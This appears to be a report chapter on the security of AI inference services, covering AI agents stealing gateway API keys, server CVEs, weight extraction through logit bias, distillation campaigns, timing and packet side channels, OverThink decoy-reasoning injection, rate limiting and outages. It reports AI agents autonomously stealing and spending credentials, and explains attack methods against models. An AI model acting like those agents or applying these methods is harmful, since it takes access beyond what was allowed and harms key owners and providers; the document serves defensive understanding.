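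In a later campaign, AI agents stole the model access they ran on. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported that from 3 October to 5 November 2026 MadPot decoys received requests from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing computer security. Because the decoys imitated model endpoints, the requests contained the agents' instructions and notes as well as their prompts. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) reports that the agents looked for AI gateways such as LiteLLM, which forward an organisation's requests to several commercial providers and store a key for each. The agents extracted the keys, tested them and put the working ones in a shared pool, which they used to pay for the model that ran the search.

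The operators graded an untested lead as level 1 and a key that made a successful call as level 2. Level 3 required a payoff, such as readable data or a balance to spend. They gave low priority to keys that had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because owners cancel them or other thieves use them up. Their methods were mostly ordinary: default administrator passwords, management pages with no login, and half-finished installations that the first visitor could claim.

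The records listed hundreds of targets, but Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* notes that not all of them were breached. Amazon linked the operators to China with moderate confidence, based on language, time zones and choice of targets. The tool's developer removed the original code, but Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* reports that copies remain available and that about 4,100 addresses may be hosting the tool. Organisations that know the subject well can lose keys too, as happened to METR, which evaluates AI models.

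AI agents mainly make attacks faster. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes a probable agent that took 348 milliseconds to find a tool for obtaining cloud passwords on a decoy Amazon server. Over 12.7 minutes it took 94 actions and tried five ways of getting data out, none of which could have yielded real data. An administrator who reads alerts once an hour could have learned of the attack only after it ended.

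### Flaws in the server software

A login would stop a stranger from using a server as designed, but it may not stop an attacker who finds a flaw in the software. Most serious flaws in inference servers fall into a few classes, and they arise because the server accepts outside data without checking that it is safe. The public catalogue of known flaws gives each one a CVE number.

Some servers accept program objects where they should accept only data. The security company Oligo found this flaw in several inference servers, including vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, and named it ShadowMQ. Parts of a server exchange messages over a network connection, and the receiving part unpacked them with Python's pickle module, which can run code hidden in a message. Anyone who could reach that connection could take over the machine. Developers had copied the vulnerable code from one project to another,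 so running two different servers gave less protection than it seemed to.

Some model servers mishandle memory when they read a complicated file. In CVE-2026-7482, Ollama didn't check the size that a model file declared for its contents. If the declared size was larger than the real one, the server read past the end of the file's data and could leak adjacent memory, such as keys or other users' prompts. CVE-2026-22778 affected vLLM servers that process video. An error message revealed where data sat in memory, and a fault in a video-decoding library let a malicious video overwrite memory. Together, these flaws could let an outsider run code on the machine that holds the weights.

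An older Ollama flaw, CVE-2024-37032, let attackers write files wherever the program had permission to, because it accepted a file path where it should have accepted only a digital fingerprint. In a typical container installation, Ollama runs with full administrator rights inside the container. About 8% of the open servers that LeakIX found still had this flaw well over a year after it became public.

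In server-side request forgery, the server fetches a web address that the attacker supplies. Because the request comes from inside the organisation's network, it may reach databases or the cloud service that issues temporary passwords. LMDeploy, another inference server, had this type of flaw in the code that loads images for a model.

LeakIX argues that without a login, anyone on the internet can exploit every future flaw in Ollama. This is the best reason to require a login even on a server with nothing secret on it. However, a login protects a university's private server better than a commercial service, because anyone can become a customer of the service and use a valid key to send a malicious video.

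### Patching without going offline

Sysdig reported that the first attack on its LMDeploy decoy came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw became public. An operator who installs updates only once a week, to avoid restarts, would usually be too late. If flaws become public at random times and a patch is available at once, the average wait for the weekly update is 84 hours. The chance that the update comes within 12.5 hours is 12.5 ÷ 168, or about 7%. In the other 93% of cases, an attacker this fast would strike before the update. Averaged over all cases, the server stays vulnerable for 72 hours beyond the 12.5-hour mark.

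Daily updates would raise the chance of updating in time to 52% and cut the average remaining exposure to under three hours. But a model server restarts slowly because it has to reload the weights into memory. If a restart takes ten minutes, weekly restarts add up to 8.7 hours of downtime a year, nearly all that a 99.9% availability target allows. Daily restarts add up to 61 hours, which lowers availability to 99.3%. It makes more sense to restart for serious flaws as soon as a patch appears and apply other patches when traffic is low. Twelve emergency restarts a year would cause two hours of downtime.

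One attack on one decoy is weak evidence for a deadline that applies to every server, since a particular server may go unnoticed for much longer. But the 107-minute median for new decoys suggests that an operator can't count on a longer delay.

An organisation with several servers can avoid the downtime through a rolling update. The load balancer stops sending new requests to one server, which finishes its current responses and restarts with the patch. Once it passes a test, it returns to service and the next one is taken out. If this takes 15 minutes per server, updating four servers takes an hour, and the three still running must be able to carry the whole load. Updating 100 servers one at a time would take 25 hours, far too long in the LMDeploy case. Updating ten at a time takes two and a half hours but removes a tenth of the capacity. Updating one server first and monitoring it also guards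 against a bad patch. An organisation with a single server has to accept the interruption or buy a second expensive machine.

Operators can't patch a flaw before a fix exists. Moses reported that an attacker tried to exploit PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in other software, four days before they became public. According to Digital Matters, as of mid-November 2026 nobody had named a fixed version for a login bypass in One API, one of the gateways on the ARTEX agents' list. Operators can reduce this risk by putting the server on a private network, so that only machines inside it, or staff connecting through a VPN (an encrypted link into the network), can reach the port. An attacker must then get into the network before exploiting the flaw, which gives the operator more time. The protection is incomplete because an attacker can use request forgery in another program to reach the server from inside.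 The VPN can also fail and lock staff out.

If outsiders need access, the operator can put an authenticating proxy in front of the inference server and set the server to accept connections only from the proxy. The proxy checks a key, can enforce a rate limit and keeps a record of requests, which Ollama doesn't do by default. It can also pass on chat requests while blocking the functions that upload, copy or delete models. Blocking them would have prevented outsiders from exploiting the Ollama memory leak even before the patch. A small proxy has no weights to load and restarts in seconds, so patching it causes little downtime.

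But the proxy can also be attacked. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes a flaw in LiteLLM versions before 1.84.0 that let attackers bypass its login. A gateway that stores keys for several providers is also a more valuable target than the Ollama server behind it. Organisations that don't need to route requests among providers are therefore safer with a web proxy that only checks a token. Those that do need a gateway can limit their losses by giving each application its own key with a spending cap, as Digital Matters recommends. The cap works even if an attacker gets past the login, though it will also stop a legitimate application that reaches it.

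## What can a customer with valid access extract?

A paying customer can learn things the provider meant to keep secret by sending many ordinary requests and studying the responses. These can reveal part of the model's weights, supply training material for a competing model, or show what other customers have asked. Someone who can watch the network can learn from the encrypted traffic without an account.

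### Calculating weights from responses

The idea of stealing a model through its interface goes back to Florian Tramèr and colleagues in 2016. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, credit them with recovering the exact weights of a logistic classifier, a simple model that might estimate whether a borrower will default. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability p:

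log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The customer chooses the inputs x and sees p, so each response gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with ten inputs has eleven unknowns, so eleven well-chosen requests are enough to solve for them. If the service returned only "yes" or "no", the customer would need many more requests.

Language models have far too many layers to extract in full, so *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) targets only the last one. Before choosing each token, a model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is its hidden width. The last layer, a matrix W, converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

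The number of independent scores is therefore much smaller than the total number of scores. For example, a toy model might have a width of 2, a vocabulary of three tokens, and a W whose third row is the sum of the first two. The third score is then always the sum of the other two, so every output lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. An attacker who collects enough outputs can see that they all lie on a plane and conclude that the width is 2.

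For a real model, the attacker collects the scores for more than h random prompts and counts the independent directions. Rounding errors make every output look slightly independent of the others, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the data vary in each direction. They then looked for a sharp drop in that variation. The method found the width of five out of six open models to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only about 757 dimensions.

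The same calculation yields the layer itself, multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. Nobody can determine that matrix from the responses alone, because the rest of the model could apply its inverse and produce exactly the same outputs.

Commercial services don't return raw scores. OpenAI's API did return the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a "logit bias" of up to 100 to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features. They added a large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside R, the token the model would normally have chosen. For each of the four,

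score(i) − score(R) = log probability(i) − log probability(R) − B

So each request reveals four scores. For a model with a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, the attacker needs 2,048 × 50,000 ÷ 4, or about 26 million requests. These can be very short, which keeps the cost low. The researchers recovered the last layer of OpenAI's babbage, which has this width, for $12, and that of the smaller ada for $4. They measured only the width of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed the widths.

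The stolen layer is a small part of the model. In the largest LLaMA model, the last layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 262 million, or 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer. A competitor can't run a model from its last layer alone, but the model's width is still of some use because it often indicates the total size.

### The features that providers restricted

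In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped letting customers request log probabilities together with "echo", a feature that returned the prompt along with the response. The combination was useful because it gave log probabilities for every position in a long prompt. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive, including by restricting logit bias.

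Milder restrictions would not have been enough. If the service shows only the top token's log probability but lets customers lower another token's score by exactly 1, an attacker can work out how likely the other token was from the small rise in the top token's probability. If the service hides probabilities but keeps logit bias, an attacker can find a token's score by raising its bias until that token becomes the answer. The best attack of this kind took 3.7 requests per score instead of 0.25, about 15 times as many. At the same price per request, extracting babbage's last layer would have cost around $180.

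Each restriction makes the service less useful to honest customers, some of whom use logit bias to keep a model's answers within a required format. Replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve part of that use and stop the attack, whereas adding random noise to the scores would make the scores less useful to everyone. The provider could also limit how many biased requests it accepts for any one prompt. But an attacker can spread requests over many accounts, so the provider would have to compare prompts across all its customers, which is itself a privacy risk.

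### Training a rival on the responses

A competitor can distill a model with ordinary prompts that call for the abilities it wants its own model (the student) to learn. Responses that show the working are especially valuable because the student can learn the method as well as the answer. The stronger model (the teacher) can also grade the student's attempts. Companies routinely use these techniques with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

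In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI and Google disclosed similar attempts against their models that month. In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse up to August, gave larger figures. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises Anthropic's accusations against seven companies. All the counts in the table come from Anthropic.

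| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Announced February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for these three companies together |
| Moonshot AI | Announced February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | (as above) |
| MiniMax | Announced February 2026 | Over 13 million | (as above) |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
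| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | June to July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |

The June and September figures for Alibaba probably overlap, so they should not be added together.

Per-account rate limits do little against such operations. Moonshot's ten-day operation involved about 300,000 requests, or fewer than six per account per day. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, around 860 per account, which is heavy but might pass for a busy programming team. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* describes one proxy network that controlled over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its extraction requests with ordinary ones. According to Anthropic, the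 prompts stood out because they were repetitive and concentrated on a few abilities. A provider can see that pattern only by looking across accounts.

Anthropic tries to keep Claude's internal reasoning hidden, but Alibaba and Moonshot allegedly tried to extract it. Infobae reports that Alibaba's operators included in every request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then used the results to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. Moonshot allegedly got around the protections by replaying material from one session in another. It also allegedly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as its own model's. If so, those questions went to a company the customers had not chosen to deal with.

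The exchanges were probably inexpensive. At three cents each, the earlier figure for a different model, 151 million exchanges would cost $4.5 million, about 2% of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. This excludes the cost of training the student model, and Anthropic's counts don't show how many of the exchanges were used in that training.

### How good is the evidence against the accused?

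Anthropic attributed the February campaigns with "high confidence". The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) lists the company's grounds: IP addresses, account metadata, patterns of behaviour, and similar observations by unnamed industry partners. Outsiders can't check any of this evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, though that doesn't make it false.

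The US government supports the accusation of distillation. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies put the total at billions of tokens, taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies may have relied partly on data from the companies that make those models, so the warning is not clearly independent confirmation. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the agencies also called distillation "the core" of the six firms' development strategy, which is a much stronger claim than that the firms did it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures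 don't measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation.

The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic later accused too. Tian called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that the whole industry uses distillation.

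Tian is right about the technique, but his reply doesn't address Anthropic's complaint about fake accounts, hidden proxies and use from a region Anthropic doesn't serve. His reply is relevant to the harder question of whether a customer who pays for text should be free to train on it. That question is part of what Fortune (2026) describes as a yearslong debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins.

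### How close does a distilled model come to the original?

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, including abilities that nobody thought to test, while a student model trained on its responses learns only from the responses it sees. The student's quality also depends on its own size and earlier training. Brown and colleagues write that distilled models "typically significantly underperform the teacher model", but they cite work from 2023 and 2024, well before anyone reported distillation campaigns on the scale of those in 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed in April 2026 that foreign companies can release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

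Both statements could be true if the student models do well on the tasks they were trained to copy and worse on others. Measuring how much Claude's responses contributed would require training the same student with and without them, and only the accused companies can do that.

A distiller also needs continued access to keep up with new models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Stolen weights go out of date too, but whoever holds them can keep using them after the provider closes every account. Distillation gives the provider repeated chances to detect the activity and block it. Zhipu allegedly gave up trying to distill the cybersecurity abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, because its defences were harder to beat, and turned to an older model.

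### What a fast reply reveals about other customers

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions. The inference server keeps its intermediate results for that text in a prompt cache and reuses them when another request begins the same way, so the response starts sooner. If several customers share the cache, one of them can send guessed text, time the response, and find out whether another customer has recently sent the same text.

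*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes such an attack, which Xinyao Zheng and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. It worked against prefix caches, which only match prompts with an identical beginning, and semantic caches, which also match prompts with a similar meaning. The attacker had to share an inference server with the victim.

Suppose a server reads 10,000 tokens a second, an invented but plausible rate. An uncached contract of 2,000 tokens then delays the response by 0.2 seconds, and a cached one by almost nothing. A rival with a copy of the contract could easily detect that difference over the internet and learn that someone else is working on the same document. Guessing one unknown word at the end of a known text is much harder, because a single token changes the delay by only 0.0001 seconds. The attacker also can't simply repeat the measurement, since the first attempt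 puts the guess in the cache. A semantic cache that returns a whole stored response gives a clearer signal, because a match saves seconds of generation.

The straightforward fix is a separate cache for each customer. If 100 customers send the same 2,000-token public document, the server spends a total of 20 seconds processing it instead of 0.2. But a customer that sends its own instructions 10,000 times a day still benefits from the cache, so the provider keeps most of the savings if most repetition happens within accounts. Alternatively, the provider can share the cache and delay the quick responses, which saves computing time but no longer gives customers faster answers.

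### What encrypted packets reveal

Chat services usually stream their responses, sending each token as soon as the model has produced it. Encryption hides the text but barely changes its length:

encrypted size = original size + a constant

An observer on the network, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, can therefore see the size of each packet and the time between packets. In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct plausible versions of responses. McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tried only to identify the topic, using a method that also works when a service sends several tokens together.

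Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. For comparison, they sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted random spaces so that caching wouldn't distort the timing. Then they trained three kinds of classifier on the packets and tested them on unseen versions of the question. Their main measure combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic) and recall (the share of the topic's conversations that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would give about 50%.

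For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Packet sizes alone were usually enough. The best classifier scored 71% to 78% on Amazon's Nova models, which were among the least exposed, and 82% to 84% on Google's Gemini models. More training data improved the attack, while making the responses more random had no clear effect.

McDonald and Bar Or then estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they reported 100% precision while finding 20% of the target conversations. That precision figure is very uncertain because the published percentages fit a test with about 2,340 unrelated conversations, so "100%" would mean no false alarms among those. A single false alarm in the test would correspond to 4.3 per 10,000 conversations, against 0.2 correct detections, and precision would fall to about 4%. McDonald and Bar Or advise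 interpreting the results conservatively. The experiment covered only one topic and single questions, and an observer might find it harder to tell money laundering from other legal subjects. However, someone who watches the same person for weeks can combine many uncertain signals.

The researchers tested three fixes. The results below are for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly exposed and hard to protect.

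| Fix | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat more data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| Insert dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Usually two to three times the traffic |

Sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. At 50 tokens a second, this delays the first words by 0.08 seconds, and the whole response finishes at the same time. Turning off streaming would hide much more, but at that rate the user would wait 20 seconds for a 1,000-token response, and an observer could still see its total length. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate gives strong protection but uses much more bandwidth and adds considerable delay.

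McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes by October, and OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. The researchers judged that this probably made the known attack impractical, although the score had fallen by less than five points. Other providers declined to act or didn't reply. Random text in every response also gives malware on the inference server a convenient place to hide stolen data, a drawback the study didn't test.

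### Pricing an output feature

A provider should weigh what each output feature reveals about the model against what honest customers gain from it. It should assume that somebody will use the feature millions of times, because one log probability is harmless but 26 million requests can reveal a layer of the model. It should also consider features in combination. Logit bias and log probabilities are each safer alone than together, so a provider can offer both but forbid customers to use them in the same request.

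Streaming and caching are worth keeping, because small changes remove much of the leak and preserve most of the speed. Offering full log probabilities together with unrestricted logit bias is hard to justify, since few customers need both. A provider can withhold the reasoning behind an answer but not the answer itself, because that is what customers pay for. Its remaining options against distillation are to watch for patterns across accounts, raise the price of heavy use, or check who its customers are.

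## How does a service stay up under overload, and what does redundancy expose?

An attacker can overload the machines that run a model without learning anything from its responses. A denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable to its legitimate users, usually by sending it more work than it can handle. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the traffic comes from many machines at once. Legitimate users can cause the same failure if too many of them send requests at the same time.

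### Short requests, long computations

Suppose an inference server can generate 100 responses at once, each at 50 tokens a second. A 1,000-token response takes 20 seconds, so the server can accept five new requests a second. A prompt of the same length, even a single sentence, can instead produce a 20,000-token response, which takes 400 seconds. If every response is that long, one new request every four seconds keeps the server full.

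In 2020, before chatbots became popular, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use as much time or energy as possible. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that a network can use very different amounts of time and energy on two inputs of the same size. One reason is that hardware can skip multiplications by zero, and a sponge example leaves fewer zeros to skip. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a later paper on such attacks, puts the increase from sponge examples at roughly 30 times for language models whose internals the attacker could inspect. In a test on a commercial translation service, a single input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

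*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, notes that an attacker who can only send queries may need a prohibitively long time to find such inputs, partly because the target slows down as the search succeeds.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, made the problem worse because the length of those steps varies so much. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid decoy problems in material that an AI application might read, such as a web page or a code repository. When a user asked an ordinary question, the model also worked on the decoy, usually out of the user's sight. It still answered correctly, so the user had no reason to complain.

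Reasoning tokens rose by up to 46 times on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and by about 12 times on MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning. Decoy images increased them by at most 2.7 times. The paper gives two maximum increases for coding agents, 12.7 and 17 times. The largest ratio is probably so high partly because an easy question normally needs little reasoning. But the absolute numbers are also high. Three reasoning models averaged about 21,000 tokens on one simple type of puzzle, more than twice what they used on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A filter for difficult questions would therefore miss some of the questions that use the most tokens.

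Kumar and colleagues say that other attacks of this kind need either access to the model's internals or many trial queries that a provider could notice, and that theirs needs neither. They found existing defences largely ineffective or harmful to the model's performance.

### Who pays for the extra work?

An attack may increase a developer's bill without taking the service down. Many applications charge users a flat fee or nothing, while their developers pay a model provider for every token. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models. If a decoy made the model generate 21,000 extra tokens, the developer would pay an extra $5.67. If 10,000 users asked about the same poisoned web page, the developer would pay an extra $56,700, while the attacker would pay only for the page.

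The provider loses computing capacity in such an attack but gets paid for it. The developer has the stronger incentive to prevent the attack, but often can't see the hidden reasoning that would reveal it. The developer can still compare the number of tokens billed with the number in the visible answers.

### Limiting each customer

A common rate limiter is the token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits, unrelated to the tokens of a language model, so they are called credits here. Each customer has a bucket that holds, for example, ten credits and gains one a second until it is full. Each request uses one credit, and the service refuses requests when the bucket is empty. If a customer with a full bucket sends 15 requests at once, ten succeed and five fail. Four seconds later, four more could succeed. In any period of t seconds, the service accepts at most 10 + t requests from that customer, so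 the bucket size limits bursts and the refill rate limits the average.

This barely affects someone who types questions into a chat page. A law firm that wants 600 contracts summarised at once would wait 590 seconds for the last summary to start, even though the firm may use less computing time in a day than a customer with steadier traffic.

Counting requests also ignores how much compute each one takes. A customer making 60 requests a minute receives 6,000 tokens a minute if each response is 100 tokens long, and 1.2 million if each is 20,000. Providers can instead deduct from the bucket for each token the model reads or writes, and deduct more for written tokens, as OpenAI's Scale Tier does. The length of a response isn't known when the request arrives, so one solution is to reserve enough for the longest response the request allows and return the unused part afterwards.

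Reserving tokens for the longest response each request allows can block honest customers. With a bucket of 50,000 tokens and a maximum response of 20,000, the service refuses a third simultaneous request even if all three responses would have been only 1,000 tokens long. The customer can set a lower maximum, but a reasoning model might then use all its tokens before it reaches the answer, and the customer would pay for an empty response.

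### Protecting the whole service

Per-customer limits don't prevent overload if they add up to more than the provider's capacity, as they usually do because customers seldom all use their full allowance at once. Admission control therefore checks the state of the whole system before it accepts a request. The server described above completes five short responses a second, so a queue of 50 means a wait of ten seconds and a queue of 500 means 100 seconds. After 100 seconds many users have left, and the server spends time on responses that nobody will read. A provider could cap the queue at 50 and refuse further requests immediately. That is unpleasant for a customer who is well within its own limit, but a quick refusal lets its program try elsewhere.

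Load shedding drops less important work so the service can complete the rest. A provider might drop overnight batch jobs before live conversations, and free users' requests before those of paying users. Heavy users of cheap batch processing lose most, because their jobs are large and easy to postpone.

When an overloaded service refuses requests, customers' programs tend to retry them, which adds to the load. Suppose a service can complete 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,100 new ones, and programs retry each failed request up to three times. If refusing a request uses no capacity, the service still completes 1,000 a second, and the other 100, or one in eleven, fail all four attempts. If each attempt fails with probability f, then f⁴ = 1 ÷ 11, so f ≈ 0.55. About 45% of attempts succeed, so completing 1,000 requests a second takes about 2,200 attempts. A 10% excess has more than doubled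 the traffic, with no increase in completed requests. In practice, refusals use some capacity, so the service may complete fewer than 1,000. Programs can reduce the problem by waiting longer after each failure, with some randomness so that they don't all retry at once.

Spending caps limit the developer's bill but can cause an outage. Suppose an application normally costs its developer $10 a day and has a monthly cap of $500. If an attack multiplied the cost by 46, the application would reach the cap in just over a day and stop working for the rest of the month unless the developer raised the cap. A daily cap of $30 would limit the loss to $30 a day and let the application restart the next morning, but it would also shut the application down on any day when legitimate use tripled. If users have accounts, a cap for each user is better because one person's expensive requests then don't cut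 off everyone else.

Spare machines would reduce the need for these refusals, but they are scarce. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) in April that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry".

### What has caused the documented outages?

Clear cases of attack are rare in providers' public reports. In November 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed repeatedly, and OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) attributed this to traffic "reflective of a DDoS attack". A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. The Stack reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested earlier that week that demand was to blame, and that OpenAI's engineers had mistaken real customers for an attack when ChatGPT first launched. OpenAI described the traffic but did not identify an attacker, so an attack is probable but not confirmed.

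The causes of DeepSeek's outages are even less clear. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise* (2026) reports that the chatbot was down for 7 hours and 13 minutes one Monday and that the company gave no reason. DeepSeek's API also had day-long outages in late January 2025, at the height of its popularity, but the publicity could have drawn both users and attackers. DDoS attacks can disable a large online service. TechRadar's *Bluesky reveals recent outage was caused by major DDoS attack* (2026) reports that the social network confirmed an attack in August 2026 that lasted about 24 hours.

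Ordinary overload is better documented. On 10 February, OpenAI had too little capacity for paying ChatGPT users for 105 minutes because one group of machines had not fully recovered from an earlier reallocation (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers turned on load shedding, disabled some retries and added machines, but some of those they moved were incompatible and caused further errors. On 30 July, OpenAI ran short again when some conversations needed more processing than the available machines could provide (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers began adding capacity 66 minutes after the trouble started, and service recovered 21 minutes later, so quicker detection would have prevented most of that outage.

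The overloaded part of an AI service may not contain a model. OpenAI (2026) describes a failure on 20 April in the system that authorises ChatGPT requests. A brief fault behind it exposed a lack of spare capacity, and retries, caching and routing then kept the system overloaded. On 14 July, a routing change sent too much web traffic to a small part of the available capacity (OpenAI, 2026). Users got errors for 40 minutes, although ChatGPT had enough machines in total.

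Protective mechanisms have caused outages too. At OpenAI, a circuit breaker, which pauses an automated process when something looks wrong, had paused the scheduling of machines while other software kept adding changes to the queue. When the circuit breaker was released on 4 March, the changes all ran at once and took many inference engines out of service (OpenAI, 2026). In September 2025, OpenAI found that misconfigured DDoS protection was blocking files its website needed, so up to 20% of page loads showed no response.

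On 23 July, maintenance at an OpenAI infrastructure provider went wrong and cut off traffic to one region (OpenAI, 2026). After the first recovery, the provider's automatic DDoS protection started dropping traffic in other regions. Such protection can misclassify traffic that returns all at once after an outage as an attack. OpenAI and the provider had to lift some of the protection by hand. The disruption lasted nearly seven hours in all.

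### Three outages on one morning

On 3 September 2026 Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about an hour and a half. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts Anthropic's first report of errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis that affected Grok for about three and a half hours. The company apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them.

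Anthropic was an obvious candidate for one of the affected "compute partners", because it rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month (Bloomberg, cited in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue but did not say whether it was the one in Memphis (Engadget, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*).

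According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI gave a separate cause for its outage, a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. and took about half an hour to fix. Some people suggested that users of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. The order of events fits, but OpenAI didn't mention extra demand in its explanation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime, and International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* found no publicly identified attack or shared fault.

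A shared cause for the Claude and Grok problems is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and there is little reason to think it also affected ChatGPT. The programming tool Cursor, which uses models from several companies, also had trouble that morning and blamed Grok and Claude. An analyst quoted by ITPro recommended that businesses arrange to use more than one model. That is sensible, but two providers are a poor backup for each other if they rent machines in the same building or if customers switching from one overload the other. Using a second provider also gives another company access to the prompts.

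### The arithmetic of extra sites

A provider can run the same model at n sites and send requests to whichever are working. If each site is down 1% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all n are down together is 0.01ⁿ. But a thief needs to get into only one of them. If each site has a 1% chance of being breached in a year, again independently, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

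| Sites | All down at once | Expected total outage per year | At least one breached in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 87.6 hours | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 52.6 minutes | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 32 seconds | 2.97% |

The second site removes almost 87 hours of downtime and the third removes only another 52 minutes, yet each adds about one percentage point to the risk of theft. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody publishes a measured yearly chance of model theft from a data centre. The same pattern holds as long as each site's chances of being down and of being breached are small. Each added site cuts downtime by a large factor, while the risk of a breach grows almost in proportion to the number of sites.

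The 32-second figure is correct only if any one site can carry the entire load. If the provider needs two of the three sites, the service is overloaded whenever at least two are down, which happens 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298% of the time, or 2.6 hours a year. The figure also depends on traffic moving instantly. In the regional failure of 23 July, OpenAI's engineers began shifting traffic 65 minutes after the errors started.

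### When sites fail together

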